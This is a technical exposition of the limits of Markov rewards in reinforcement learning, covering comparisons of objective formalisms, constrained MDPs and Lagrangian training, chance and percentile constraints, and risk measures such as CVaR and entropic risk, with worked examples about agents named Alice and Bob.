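A single reward cannot always express the same ranking of policies in two environments. Suppose Bob starts in room 1 with probability w and otherwise in room 2, then tidies the room or doesn't, and stops. Alice most prefers the policy of tidying whichever room he is in, least prefers tidying neither, and is indifferent between tidying only room 1 and tidying only room 2. Let d₁ and d₂ be the extra reward for tidying each room. Alice's ranking requires both to be positive and w d₁ = (1 − w) d₂. At w = 0.5, d₁ and d₂ must be equal, but at w = 0.9, d₂ must be nine times d₁. No reward therefore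 fits both environments, even if it can depend on the entire transition.

### Comparing seventeen ways to state an objective

If Markov rewards miss some rankings, the next thing to ask is which other formats include them. Subramani and colleagues compare seventeen formats, or formalisms. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every policy ordering that the other can. They settle all 289 ordered pairs, counting each formalism paired with itself. Several turn out to be equally expressive:

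| Group | Equally expressive formalisms | What ranks the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Inner | A function of one return; a function of several returns; any function of the trajectory | The expected value of the function |
| Outer | A function of several expected returns; a function of the occupancy measure; a function of the distribution of trajectories | The value of the function |
| Direct rankings | A ranking of lists of expected returns; of occupancy measures; of distributions of trajectories | The ranking itself |

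Surprisingly, a function of a single return can express as much as an arbitrary function of the trajectory. The proof encodes the whole trajectory in the return. For example, suppose there are ten possible transitions, with rewards from 0 to 9, and the discount factor is 0.01. If a trajectory starts with rewards 3, 7 and 2, its return begins 3.0702, and the digits of the full return identify every transition. The outer function can then decode the trajectory and assign it any value.

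This requires unlimited precision and a function f that can be as irregular as needed. A double-precision number holds about sixteen digits, enough for eight steps in this example. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that the three inner formalisms would not be equivalent in many practical situations.

The outer group relies on a large number of reward functions. Each transition can have its own, which is 1 for that transition and 0 for all others. The list of expected returns is then the occupancy measure, so functions of these returns are the same as functions of the occupancy measure. Among stationary policies, the occupancy measure also determines the distribution of trajectories. An environment with four states and three actions needs 48 reward functions, and the number grows with the square of the number of states.

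For stationary policies, the outer group can do everything the inner group can, since the expected value of any function of the trajectory depends only on the distribution of trajectories. The reverse is false, and the counterexample is a threshold on a probability. Suppose Bob produces trajectory A with probability p and trajectory B otherwise. Alice wants A to have a probability of at least one half, and doesn't care about anything beyond that. Under an inner objective, the policy's score is

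p f(A) + (1 − p) f(B),

a straight line in p. Alice is indifferent between p = 0.5 and p = 1, so the line must be flat. But then p = 0.1 ties with them as well, although it fails her requirement. Since f can be any function of the trajectory, this also rules out every reward that depends on the past.

Many of the remaining formalisms are incomparable, meaning that each can produce rankings that the other can't. Linear temporal logic is a language for statements about a whole trajectory, such as "Bob never leaves the office", and it ranks policies by the probability that the statement is true. Suppose Bob leaves with probability α at each step and can't return. If α is 0, the statement is certainly true. For any α above 0, even 0.001, he is certain to leave eventually, so the probability is 0. The policy with α = 0 therefore ranks first and all the others tie for last.

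No Markov reward can produce this ranking because expected return changes continuously with α, so if all policies with α above 0 tie, α = 0 must tie too. For example, with a reward of 1 for each step in the office and γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 10, and leaving with probability 0.001 at each step is worth about 9.91. Reward machines, which use a finite memory to choose between reward functions, fail for the same reason. The long-run average reward per step does produce the ranking, since the time spent in the office before leaving is negligible over an infinite run.

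A logical statement is either true or false of a trajectory. In an environment without chance, it gives each deterministic policy a score of 0 or 1, so it can't put three of them in strict order, though a Markov reward can. Average reward ignores anything that affects only the first few steps, while logical statements and Markov rewards can both take such things into account.

Regularised reinforcement learning adds a term to the objective that depends on the policy's action probabilities. With a bonus for randomness, a coin toss between two actions can rank above either action alone. An inner objective can't produce this ranking because it gives the coin toss the average of the two actions' scores. Subramani and colleagues find that each of five formalisms can express a ranking that none of the other four can: regularised reinforcement learning, average reward, temporal logic, reward machines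 and outer functions of a single expected return.

Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms is tractable to optimise in general. They also note that if only finitely many trajectories are possible, any ranking of trajectory distributions that the inner group cannot express must violate independence or continuity. Someone who accepts those axioms may see little to gain from using more expressive formalisms.

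### Policies with memory

Subramani and colleagues compare only rankings of stationary policies, and some of their equivalences fail for policies with memory. For example, one of the two earlier policies tosses a fair coin at every step, and the other tosses once and repeats the result. Suppose each runs for two steps without discounting, and Bob receives +1 for one action and −1 for the other.

The two policies have equal occupancy measures, and both have an expected return of 0. But the first policy gets returns of 2, 0 and −2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, while the second gets 2 or −2 with equal probability. The second policy therefore has twice the chance of a loss (50% rather than 25%) and twice the variance (4 rather than 2).

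Any function of expected returns gives these two policies the same value, however many reward functions it combines. An inner objective can separate them, for example by scoring a run 1 if it doesn't lose and 0 if it does. So once Alice's ranking includes policies with memory, some inner objectives can't be written as functions of expected returns, though all of them can still be written as functions of the distribution of trajectories. Subramani and colleagues point out that a reward machine can also separate policies with the same occupancy measure. If the machine records Bob's first action and gives a reward of 1 when his second matches it, the two policies get 1/2 and 1 on average.

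Their negative results still hold when policies can have memory. If a formalism can't produce some ranking of the stationary policies, it can't produce any larger ranking that contains it. So even with memory, Markov rewards still can't express the meal task, and inner objectives still can't express a threshold on a probability.

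## Constraints on expected costs and on probabilities

Suppose Alice requires that Bob end with a return of 0 at most 20% of the time in the safe-or-risky problem (5 for certain, or 11 or 0 at even odds). If he takes the risk with probability p, he ends with 0 with probability p/2, so p can be at most 0.4. His expected return is 5 + 0.5p, so his best policy is to gamble with probability 0.4, which gives an expected return of 5.2. The only deterministic policy that satisfies the rule is never gambling, which gives a return of 5.

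### The constrained decision process

A constrained MDP has an ordinary reward R and also one or more costs C₁, …, Cₙ, with limits d₁, …, dₙ. A cost, like a reward, assigns a number to every transition. The agent must

maximise J(π) subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] ≤ dᵢ for every i.

Alice's rule fits this form if the unlucky outcome has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.2. The basic reference on constrained MDPs is Eitan Altman's 1999 book. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) draws on it to ask whether such problems reduce to ordinary MDPs.

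Expected return and expected costs are all linear in the occupancy measure, so the problem is a linear programme. Let x(s, a) be the occupancy measure's total for action a in state s, let μ(s) be the probability of starting in s, and let R(s, a) and Cᵢ(s, a) be averages over the possible next states. The programme is

maximise Σ₍s, a₎ R(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ₍s′, a′₎ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s,

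Σ₍s, a₎ Cᵢ(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ dᵢ for every i, and x(s, a) ≥ 0.

The equation for each state sets its visits equal to its starts plus its arrivals. Any x that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. In the example, the equation for the starting state is x(safe) + x(risky) = 1. The problem is then to maximise 5 x(safe) + 5.5 x(risky) while keeping 0.5 x(risky) no greater than 0.2. The solution is x(safe) = 0.6 and x(risky) = 0.4.

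As with a single reward, memory gives no advantage here. Randomisation is a different matter.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Without limits on costs, some corner of the polytope of occupancy measures is always optimal, and every corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. A limit may cut off the best corner. The best remaining point can then lie partway along an edge of the original polytope, where the policy mixes actions. In the example, the polytope is effectively a line from p = 0 to p = 1, and Alice's rule cuts it at 0.4.

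If some policy meets all n limits, then some optimal policy randomises in at most n states. Szepesvári credits this bound to Altman. It holds because a corner of a linear programme has at most as many positive variables as constraints, not counting the constraints that keep variables from being negative. The linear programme for this problem has one equation per state, plus the n limits. Each state that the agent visits needs at least one action with a positive x(s, a), so at most n positive variables are left for second or third actions. A robot with 10,000 states and two limits therefore needs to randomise in at most two states.

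The best action in one state can also depend on what would have happened in another. In one of Szepesvári's examples, an agent must maximize the average of a main measure while keeping the average of a second measure from falling below zero. It starts in a left or a right room, and only its first step counts. Starting in the right room earns 1 on both measures. In the left room, staying earns 0 on both, while moving right earns 1 on the main measure and −1 on the second. If the agent starts on the left 80% of the time, its starts on the right contribute 0.2 to the second measure, which lets it move right in a quarter of its starts on the left. If it starts on the left only half the time, it can always move right. So no single policy is best for every starting distribution, as one would be in an ordinary MDP. If the agent applied the limit only after seeing that it was in the left room, it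 would never move right.

Designers may not want random behaviour in systems such as websites and self-driving cars, Szepesvári's examples, because a random choice is hard to explain or reproduce. But if they allow only deterministic policies, even finding out whether one meets the limits is NP-hard. The proof, which he takes from Eugene Feinberg, uses the problem of finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once. Suppose there are four towns, the discount factor is 1/2, and the agent receives 1 each time it leaves home. A full tour brings it home every four steps, for a return of 1 + 1/16 + 1/256 + … = 16/15. An upper and a lower limit can together require exactly that return. A deterministic policy that comes home repeats one loop, and only a loop through all four towns gives 16/15, so finding a policy that meets the limits means finding a tour. A randomised policy may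 reach the same average by mixing shorter loops with trips that never come home, so the linear programme doesn't solve the tour problem.

### A penalty does not replace the limit

Alice might try to turn her rule into a penalty of c whenever Bob ends with 0. His expected return becomes

J = 5 + 0.5p − c·p/2 = 5 + (1 − c)p/2.

Bob should always gamble if c is below 1 and never gamble if c is above 1. At c = 1, both actions are worth 5, and so is every mixture of them. The policy Alice wants is then optimal, but so is always gambling, which ends with 0 half the time. A learner that maximises this reward may return either one.

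A different Markov reward would not help, because every Markov reward makes some deterministic policy optimal, and neither of the two deterministic policies solves this problem. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right penalty turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one.

The penalty of 1 is the expected return Bob gains per unit of probability that Alice adds to her limit. If she relaxes the limit from 20% to 21%, he can gamble with probability 0.42 and earn 5.21 instead of 5.20. This rate is the Lagrange multiplier, usually written λ. It gives the correct trade-off between return and risk at the limit, but does not determine how much risk to take. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy has the same expected winnings against an opponent who picks at random, but only picking at random is safe once the opponent can adapt.

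A penalty works better for an outright ban. If Alice wanted never to get a return of 0, any penalty c above 1 would make never gambling the only optimal policy. She would still need to know the payoffs to choose c. If the lucky outcome paid 21 instead of 11, c would have to exceed 11.

Reproducing the whole policy ordering is harder still. Skalse and Abate define an objective that ranks policies by the constrained quantity until it reaches its threshold, and by the main reward after that. They prove that no Markov reward gives this ordering unless the two rewards rank policies identically, no policy gets above the threshold, or none falls below it. In Alice's case, p = 0.4 comes first, followed by smaller values of p down to 0, and then by the forbidden values, from just over 0.4 up to 1. No linear function of p gives this ranking. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and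 colleagues, 2021) places constrained MDPs in a larger class of problems, whose objectives are convex functions of the occupancy measure, and shows that rewards that stay fixed over time cannot express this class. The result does not rule out a reward that changes during training.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

Lagrangian training changes λ as the agent learns. The agent tries to maximise R − λC, which is an ordinary reward at any given moment. Meanwhile λ rises if the expected cost is over the limit and falls if it is under. For Alice's rule, small gradient steps change the two quantities at the rates

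change in p = (1 − λ)/2 and change in λ = (p − 0.4)/2.

The right answer, p = 0.4 and λ = 1, is the only point where neither p nor λ changes. Training that starts elsewhere doesn't approach it. If both are updated with the same very small step size, (p − 0.4)² + (λ − 1)² stays constant, so they circle that point forever. Starting from p = 0.2 and λ = 1, the chance of ending with 0 swings between 10% and 30%. It averages 20% over each cycle, although the policy breaks the rule half the time.

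The relative speed of the updates matters too. Szepesvári simulated an agent that wants to take an action as rarely as possible but must take it at least half the time. When the multiplier adapted faster than the policy, the policy eventually settled on taking the action half the time. When the policy adapted faster, it kept swinging between always and never taking the action. According to Szepesvári, nearly all the papers on constrained MDPs that update the two at different speeds update the policy faster. Even with the faster multiplier, the policy oscillated and converged slowly in a problem with only two actions, which worried him, and he knew of no complete proof that the method works in general.

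Whether a good average is enough depends on how the policies are used. Alice can store every policy from training and draw one at random for each later run, which gives her an average risk of 20%. If Bob uses only the last policy, his risk may be that of any point in the cycle. A good average also does not rule out harm during training, since a period at 10% does not help anyone hurt during a period at 30%.

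Making the last policy itself reliable requires damping the cycle. One way is to pull p and λ slightly towards zero at each update, in proportion to their size. With a pull of 0.01, the two rates become (1 − λ)/2 − 0.01p and (p − 0.4)/2 − 0.01λ, and training spirals in to p ≈ 0.42. The chance of ending with 0 is then about 21%, slightly over the limit, because the damping also shifts the solution. If the designer lowers the limit used in training to 19%, p settles just under 0.4, and the final policy satisfies Alice's rule and earns almost the full 5.2.

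Szepesvári concludes that constrained MDPs are genuinely different from ordinary ones, and that the reward hypothesis appears limiting for problems with such constraints. He also thinks the success of Lagrangian methods is a reason to keep working on single rewards, because a learner built for one reward can be reused inside a procedure that adjusts the penalty. These conclusions are compatible because a sequence of rewards can guide an agent to the right policy even if none of them expresses the task on its own. Bowling and colleagues instead see the failure as a fault in the goals, because such goals can violate the axioms.

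### Expected costs, bad events and low returns

In a problem with one choice, a limit on expected cost can also limit the probability of a bad outcome. Over longer runs, limiting the expected cost and limiting the probability are different requirements. Suppose one can-collecting robot needs a single rescue on 20% of days, while another needs ten rescues on 2% of days. Both average 0.2 rescues a day, so any limit on expected rescues allows both or neither, but the first is ten times as likely to need rescuing on a given day.

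A chance constraint requires an event to have at least, or at most, a stated probability. If the event is reaching a particular state, the constraint can be written as a limit on expected cost by assigning a cost of 1 to the first visit only, with no discounting. This takes one extra bit of memory to record whether the state has been visited, unless the run ends there. If every visit has a cost of 1, the expected cost is at least as large as the probability, so limiting the cost to 0.2 also keeps the probability at or below 0.2, but may be too strict. A robot that needs five rescues on 10% of days, and none on the others, would fail because its expected cost is 0.5, even though its probability of needing a rescue is only 0.1. Discounting can make the limit too lenient. At γ = 0.9, a rescue that is certain to happen twenty steps from now has an expected discounted cost of only 0.12, so it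 would pass.

Alice may also want to limit the probability that the return falls below some level. Even a robot that needs no rescue can have a poor day because it finds no cans. To satisfy this kind of limit, the agent may need to know its total so far. Suppose Bob makes the safe-or-risky choice three times, and Alice wants the chance of a total below 20 to be at most 40%. If he decides in advance what to do in each round, he can't get this chance below 50%. For example, gambling once gives 21 or 10 with equal probability. He can do better by gambling first and using the result to decide what to do next. If he wins, he plays safe twice and ends with 21. If he loses, he gambles twice more and has a one in four chance of ending with 22. His chance of a total below 20 is then 1/2 × 3/4 = 37.5%.

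In *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, Haase and Kiefer (2014) study this problem for costs that are non-negative whole numbers. They ask, for instance, whether a research project has a strategy that keeps it within budget with probability at least 0.85. They point out that minimising the expected cost may give the wrong answer. Someone who must not be late may do better to walk than to wait for a bus that is faster on average.

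In their setting, the best policy can be deterministic if it depends on both the current state and the cost so far. One can find it by copying every state for each possible cost up to the budget, then solving the larger MDP with standard methods. But a budget of 1,000,000 takes seven digits to write and produces about a million copies of each state, and each further digit multiplies that number by ten. Haase and Kiefer prove that the problem is EXP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. If the MDP has no loops, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which still makes a fast general method very unlikely. Minimising expected cost, by contrast, takes only polynomial time.

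### Several probabilities at once

Alice may want several events to occur, each with at least some minimum probability. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three actions. The first reaches target A with probability 0.6 and never reaches target B. The second reaches B with probability 0.8 and never reaches A. The third reaches both with probability 0.5. Suppose Alice wants to reach A with probability at least 0.55 and B with probability at least 0.2. No single action meets both requirements, but choosing between the first and third with equal probability reaches A with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.25.

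If a run never leaves a target after reaching it, then for every achievable combination of probabilities there is a stationary randomised policy that achieves it, and a linear programme finds that policy in polynomial time. Etessami and colleagues also allow requirements on the entire trajectory, such as "every request eventually receives a response". Their algorithm is still polynomial in the size of the MDP, but its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the logical formulas that express the requirements, as it already can for a single formula.

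Meeting these broader requirements can take both randomisation and memory. Suppose Alice wants some chance that Bob stays in the office forever and some chance that he leaves for good. No stationary policy gives both outcomes a chance, since any positive chance of leaving at each step makes him certain to leave eventually. A deterministic policy also makes one of the two outcomes certain. Bob can satisfy Alice by tossing a coin at the first step only to decide whether to leave, and remembering that he has done so. Etessami and colleagues use an example with the same structure.

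They also consider the curve of best trade-offs, which shows how far one probability can rise before another must fall. Even with two targets, this curve can have too many corners to list in polynomial time, so their method approximates it. The approximation can reach any chosen accuracy, in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and the inverse of the error.

*Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) extends this to totals and averages. A percentile query is a request for a policy that meets a list of requirements, such as arriving within a set time in half of all runs, arriving within a longer time in 95% of them, and using less than a set amount of fuel in half. Each requirement has its own probability, and the query does not directly constrain how often they hold together. Two requirements that each hold in 60% of runs may hold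 together in as few as 20%.

The memory a policy needs can grow exponentially with the number of requirements. Suppose a kitchen serves Bob fish or meat at random at ten lunches in a row. He then chooses what to eat at ten dinners, and each dinner must be the opposite of the corresponding lunch. This amounts to twenty events that must each have probability 1, two for each lunch and its corresponding dinner: at least one of the two meals is fish, and at least one is meat. Bob has to remember ten random results, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 memory states. Randour and colleagues use this construction to prove the general lower bound on memory, and show that deciding whether a policy can reach every target with probability 1 is PSPACE-complete.

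For most of the payoffs they study, their algorithms take polynomial time in the size of the model for a fixed list of requirements. These payoffs include the total cost until a run reaches its target, provided that costs are never negative. They regard the algorithms as practical because models are usually large and the lists of requirements short.

If costs can be negative, no algorithm can answer every query, even with four totals, a limit of 0 on each and a required probability of 1. The proof encodes a simple computer whose memory is two counters. Bob's actions represent the computer's steps, and each counter appears in two of the totals, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Random checks leave one of the totals above 0 if Bob has misreported a counter. A suitable policy therefore exists exactly when the computer runs forever, which no algorithm can decide for every such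 computer.

Discounted returns, the usual kind in reinforcement learning, were also difficult. Randour and colleagues connected their exact percentile problem to a long-standing open question, and nobody knew whether any algorithm could always solve the exact problem. They gave an approximate method that is reliable except when a return lies within a chosen small distance of its threshold. The approximate problem is still NP-hard, even with a single requirement.

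## Risk attitudes toward the distribution of returns

A limit on the probability of a low return treats all returns below the threshold alike, whether they miss it by 1 or by 1,000. A cautious designer usually also cares how bad the bad runs are and how much average return to give up to avoid them. Economists and financial regulators use several formulas for such attitudes. Each formula assigns a score to the distribution of the return G, and most of these scores depend on more than its mean.

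### Formulas for risk

Economists often describe caution with a concave utility function, which rises more slowly as the return grows. Alice then maximises the inner objective E[f(G)], the expected utility of her return G. Exponential utility is f(c) = 1 − e^(−αc), where c is the return and a larger α means more aversion to risk. Skalse and Abate print it without the minus sign in the exponent, which would make higher returns worse. Isoelastic utility is (c^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α), or ln c when α = 1. Quadratic utility is c − αc², which makes sense only up to c = 1/(2α) because it falls after that.

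A variance penalty lowers a policy's score for returns above the mean as well as below it. If the penalty is 0.3 times the variance, an even chance of 0 or 10 scores 5 − 7.5 = −2.5, which is worse than a certain 0. Semi-variance, one of several risk terms that Chen and Dang (2026) allow for in *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization*, counts only shortfalls below the mean. With the same multiplier, the gamble scores 5 − 3.75 = 1.25, which is better than a certain 0.

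Value at risk at level α is the largest number that the return falls below with probability at most α. Here α is a share of the runs, not a degree of risk aversion. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, warn that another definition in use gives a different value when the quantile isn't unique. For example, if the return is equally likely to be 11 or 0, every number from 0 to 11 is a median. At α = 0.5, their definition, the one given above, gives 11 and the other gives 0.

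Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. An equivalent formula is

CVaR_α(G) = max over z of { z − E[max(z − G, 0)]/α }.

Suppose a policy returns 10 in 95% of runs and −1,000 in the other 5%. At α = 0.1 its value at risk is 10, the same as if the loss could not happen, while its CVaR is −495. CVaR has become a standard measure in banking regulation, according to Hau and colleagues.

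Entropic risk converts expected exponential utility into units of return. With risk aversion β > 0, it equals −(1/β) ln E[e^(−βG)], which is the guaranteed return that an agent with this utility would value as much as the random return G. If G is normally distributed, this is the mean minus β/2 times the variance. Entropic value at risk adds a level α and takes the maximum over β of −(1/β) ln(E[e^(−βG)]/α). It is never higher than CVaR at the same level.

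The table applies these to the choice between a sure 5 and an even chance of 11 or 0.

| Criterion | Formula or level | Safe | Risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | E[G] | 5 | 5.5 |
| Exponential utility | E[1 − e^(−0.1G)] | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Variance penalty | E[G] − 0.1 Var(G) | 5 | 2.48 |
| Entropic risk | −10 ln E[e^(−0.1G)] | 5 | 4.06 |
| Value at risk | α = 0.8 | 5 | 11 |
| CVaR | α = 0.8 | 5 | 4.13 |
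| Entropic value at risk | α = 0.8 | 5 | 1.97 |

CVaR approaches the mean as α approaches 1, so it prefers the gamble once α is above 11/12.

### Why new rewards cannot add caution

When Bob makes a single choice, Alice can make him cautious by replacing the payoffs with their utilities. Skalse and Abate ask whether this works in general. Given a reward R₁ with return G₁ and a concave function f, is there a second Markov reward R₂ whose return is f(G₁)?

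Their theorem shows that, apart from trivial cases, a Markov reward cannot express a strictly increasing, nonlinear function f of the return. Suppose two rewards share a discount factor γ of at least 0.5, and their returns G₁ and G₂ rank all infinite sequences of state-action pairs in the same order. Then there are constants a and b, with b positive, such that G₁ = b·G₂ + a for every sequence. Applying a strictly increasing f to the return preserves the ranking of trajectories, so a Markov reward can express f only if f is a straight line. This rules out exponential, isoelastic and quadratic utility.

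A small case shows why. Let γ = 0.5, and suppose three transitions have rewards of 0, 1 and 4. Receiving 1 at every step gives a return of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Receiving 4 at the second step and 0 at all others also gives 2. A new reward that ranks trajectories in the same order must preserve this tie. If its three values are x, y and z, then

2y = 2x + ½(z − x), so y = x + ¼(z − x).

The middle reward has to stay a quarter of the way from the lowest to the highest. Taking square roots would change the rewards from 0, 1 and 4 to 0, 1 and 2, putting the middle one halfway, and the two returns would become 2 and 1.

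The same argument determines every other reward between the lowest and the highest. If γ is at least 0.5, for each such reward there is a schedule of highest and lowest rewards with the same return as receiving that reward forever. This is because all the later steps together weigh at least as much as the current one, which leaves no gaps between the achievable returns. Skalse and Abate find these schedules by writing numbers in base 1/γ.

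They leave open whether the theorem needs the condition on γ, but it does need some lower bound. Suppose γ = 0.1, and one reward has values 0, 0.5 and 1 while another has values 0, 0.6 and 1. All later steps together can shift the return by at most about 0.11 times the weight of the current step, so the first step at which two trajectories differ always determines which has the higher return. Both rewards therefore rank all trajectories the same way, but neither return is an affine function of the other.

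The theorem also covers sequences that a particular environment could never produce. If only one route leads to each state, as in a tree, and every route ends in a state with zero reward forever, a Markov reward can encode any f, because the last move before the end identifies the whole trajectory. Alice can give zero reward until that move and then give f(G₁), scaled up to undo the discounting. Skalse and Abate set this case aside because they want a reward that works in every environment.

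The theorem assumes a constant discount, so it doesn't contradict the earlier case, in which a discount that varies with the payoff expresses exponential utility exactly.

### A plan that Bob later wants to change

Suppose Alice uses CVaR with α = 0.5, so that she looks at the mean of the worst half of outcomes. A fair coin gives Bob either a sure 20 or the choice between the safe and the risky action. Before the toss, he compares two plans:

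- If he plans to gamble, he gets 20 with probability 1/2, 11 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 1/4. The worst half averages 5.5.
- If he plans to play safe, he gets 20 or 5 with equal probability. The worst half averages 5.

Gambling is the better plan. Suppose the coin then sends him to the choice, and he applies the same criterion again. The safe action scores 5. The risky action scores 0, because the worst half of its outcomes is the 0, so he now prefers the safe action.

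This is time inconsistency, as with the taxi that changed its plan after a coin toss. Before the toss, the worst half of outcomes contains all the runs that reach the choice, so Bob wants the highest average over those runs. Once he reaches the choice, the sure 20 is no longer possible, and the worst half contains only the unlucky gambles. Anyone who trains an agent on CVaR has to decide whether it should follow the judgement made before the toss or the one made at the choice.

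One response is to commit to the first plan. In Chen and Dang's formulation, the agent chooses a whole policy at the start and applies it at every later decision. The result is the best pre-commitment plan. It is also the policy the agent would choose later if the objective splits into a recursion over time; otherwise, the agent may later prefer a different one.

An agent can stick to its original plan by keeping z fixed in the formula for CVaR. In the coin example, z = 15 maximizes the formula for the plan to gamble. If Bob keeps z at 15 when he reaches the choice, he compares average shortfalls below 15. Playing safe falls short by 10, while gambling falls short by 4 or 15, an average of 9.5, so he still gambles. In longer problems, he generally has to track his return so far to know how large the shortfall will be.

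Chen and Dang train neural networks to find such plans. Their main test is a pension problem in which a retiree decides how much to withdraw and how to invest the rest. The best withdrawal jumps between its lower and upper limits, so they needed a proof that allows for discontinuous policies. They prove that, under regularity conditions, the optimal value of the training objective converges in probability to the true optimum as the networks and the training sample grow.

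Bob could instead predict that he will play safe if he reaches the choice, and take that as given when he plans. His prospects before the toss are then worth 5. If he could give up 0.2 to bind himself to gamble, he would do so, and his prospects would be worth 5.3. Without a way to bind himself, he ends up with a plan he won't abandon, but it scores 0.5 less than the best one.

A third approach replaces the criterion with a nested risk measure, which applies CVaR one step at a time, starting from the end. At the choice, the gamble is worth 0 and the safe action 5. Before the toss, Bob substitutes the value of his planned action for the choice and applies CVaR to the coin. The result is 0 if he plans to gamble and 5 if he plans to play safe, so he prefers the safe action at both points.

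The nested measure is consistent in this way, but it no longer describes the worst half of outcomes. It takes the worst half of the worst half, and becomes harsher with every step. Suppose ten fair coins each pay 1 or 0. If Bob sees the coins one at a time, their nested CVaR is 0. If he sees them all at once, it is about 3.77, the average of the worst half of the totals. The distribution of totals is the same in both cases.

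David Kreps and Evan Porteus gave a general theory of such preferences in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (1978). Their axioms keep an agent's choices consistent over time but let the agent care about when it learns a gamble's outcome. Such an agent may prefer to hear a result today rather than tomorrow, even if the news can't change anything it does. This may suit a person who dislikes waiting for news, but it is odd for a designer who cares only about the final total.

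### Which criteria allow planning backwards

Dynamic programming is the standard way to solve a known MDP. It finds the best action in each state at the last step, then uses those results to find the best action at the step before, and so on. The Bellman equation links one step to the next. The method assumes that the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on what happened before or what might have happened instead.

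Entropic risk has this property if there is no discounting. With an aversion of 0.1, Bob prefers safety at the choice by 5 to 4.06, and before the toss by 9.92 to 9.14. Ronald Howard and James Matheson published the recursion for it in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972). If V(s) is the best score from state s onwards and V(s′) is the best score from the next state at the following step, then

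V(s) = max over a of −(1/β) ln Σ₍s′₎ P(s′ | s, a) e^(−β[R(s, a, s′) + V(s′)]).

It works because e^(−β(x + y)) = e^(−βx) · e^(−βy). The reward x that Bob has already collected multiplies every option's score by the same factor, e^(−βx), so it can't affect which option is best.

In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) prove that a criterion must have two properties for dynamic programming to always optimise it exactly.

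One of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms is independence, which requires the preference between two options to stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option at the same odds. CVaR violates this axiom in the coin example, because a sure 5 beats the gamble on its own but loses to it when both come with an even chance of paying 20 instead.

The other property, translation, requires that adding the same amount to every return in two distributions never reverse their ranking. Most concave utilities lack this property. With square-root utility and nothing collected so far, a sure 5 scores 2.24 and the gamble scores 1.66, so Bob takes the sure 5. If he has already collected 100, the sure 5 scores √105 ≈ 10.247 and the gamble scores ½(√100 + √111) ≈ 10.268, so he gambles. His best action therefore depends on how much he has already collected as well as on the current state.

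By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a continuous criterion with the first property ranks distributions by an expected utility. If it also has the second property, the utility must be linear or exponential. So for problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the mean and the entropic measures are the only continuous criteria that dynamic programming always optimises exactly, apart from transformations of them that give the same ranking. The entropic measures include risk-seeking ones, where β is negative. Value at risk isn't continuous, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but it is still ruled out because it violates independence.

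Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns from each state, where ordinary methods estimate only the mean. Marthe and colleagues show that this extra information does not enlarge the set of criteria that one can optimise exactly. The coin example shows why. Even with the exact return distribution of every action, a backward procedure that compares actions by CVaR picks the sure 5 at the choice and misses the better plan.

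Scoring a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one. A backward pass can compute the variance, for example, by tracking the mean return and the mean squared return together. No such set of statistics is known for CVaR, but one can approximate it by summarising each return distribution with N equally weighted points. Marthe and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error that grows with the square of the number of steps and is inversely proportional to N. For CVaR, the bound is multiplied by 1/α, so the guarantee is weakest for rare disasters. In a chain of 70 steps with random rewards of 0 or 1 and 1,000 points, the bound at α = 0.1 is 24.5, on a scale from 0 to 70. The errors they measured grew at the predicted rate but were much smaller than the bound.

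Discounting removes even entropic risk from the list. It scales the payoff of a gamble that Bob faces after h steps by γʰ, so his effective risk aversion there is βγʰ. He is indifferent between a sure 5 and the gamble when his aversion is about 0.033. If β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, he takes the sure 5 when the choice comes after ten steps but gambles when it comes after eleven. One can still plan backwards by using a different aversion at each step, a method that Marthe and colleagues credit to Kun-Jen Chung and Matthew Sobel, but the resulting policy depends on the time as well as the state.

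### A flaw in a popular method for CVaR

When Bob follows his original plan, he acts at the choice as if α were 1, since every run that gets there belongs to the worst half. This suggests another way to plan backwards, which is to carry the risk level along with the state and adjust it after each chance event. Hau and colleagues trace the idea to a formula by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler. If the first state is s with probability p(s), then for a fixed policy

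CVaR_α(G) = min over ζ of Σₛ ζ(s) · CVaR_{αζ(s)/p(s)}(G | s).

The weights ζ(s) must add up to 1, and no ζ(s) may exceed p(s)/α. Within these limits, an imagined opponent shifts probability towards the states that are worst for the agent. In 2015 Yinlam Chow and colleagues turned this into a method for finding the best policy by choosing the best action separately for each state and risk level. Many later papers adopted the method, including work on motion planning for automated vehicles.

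Hau and colleagues prove with a counterexample that the method can fail. They set α to 0.5, and the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. The second state always gives a return of 10. In the first state, a risky action gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4, and a safe action gives 0. With the risky action, the worst half of outcomes is a 20% chance of −50 and a 30% chance of 10, which averages −14. With the safe action, the worst half is all zeros, so the best possible CVaR is 0, but the method computes 4.

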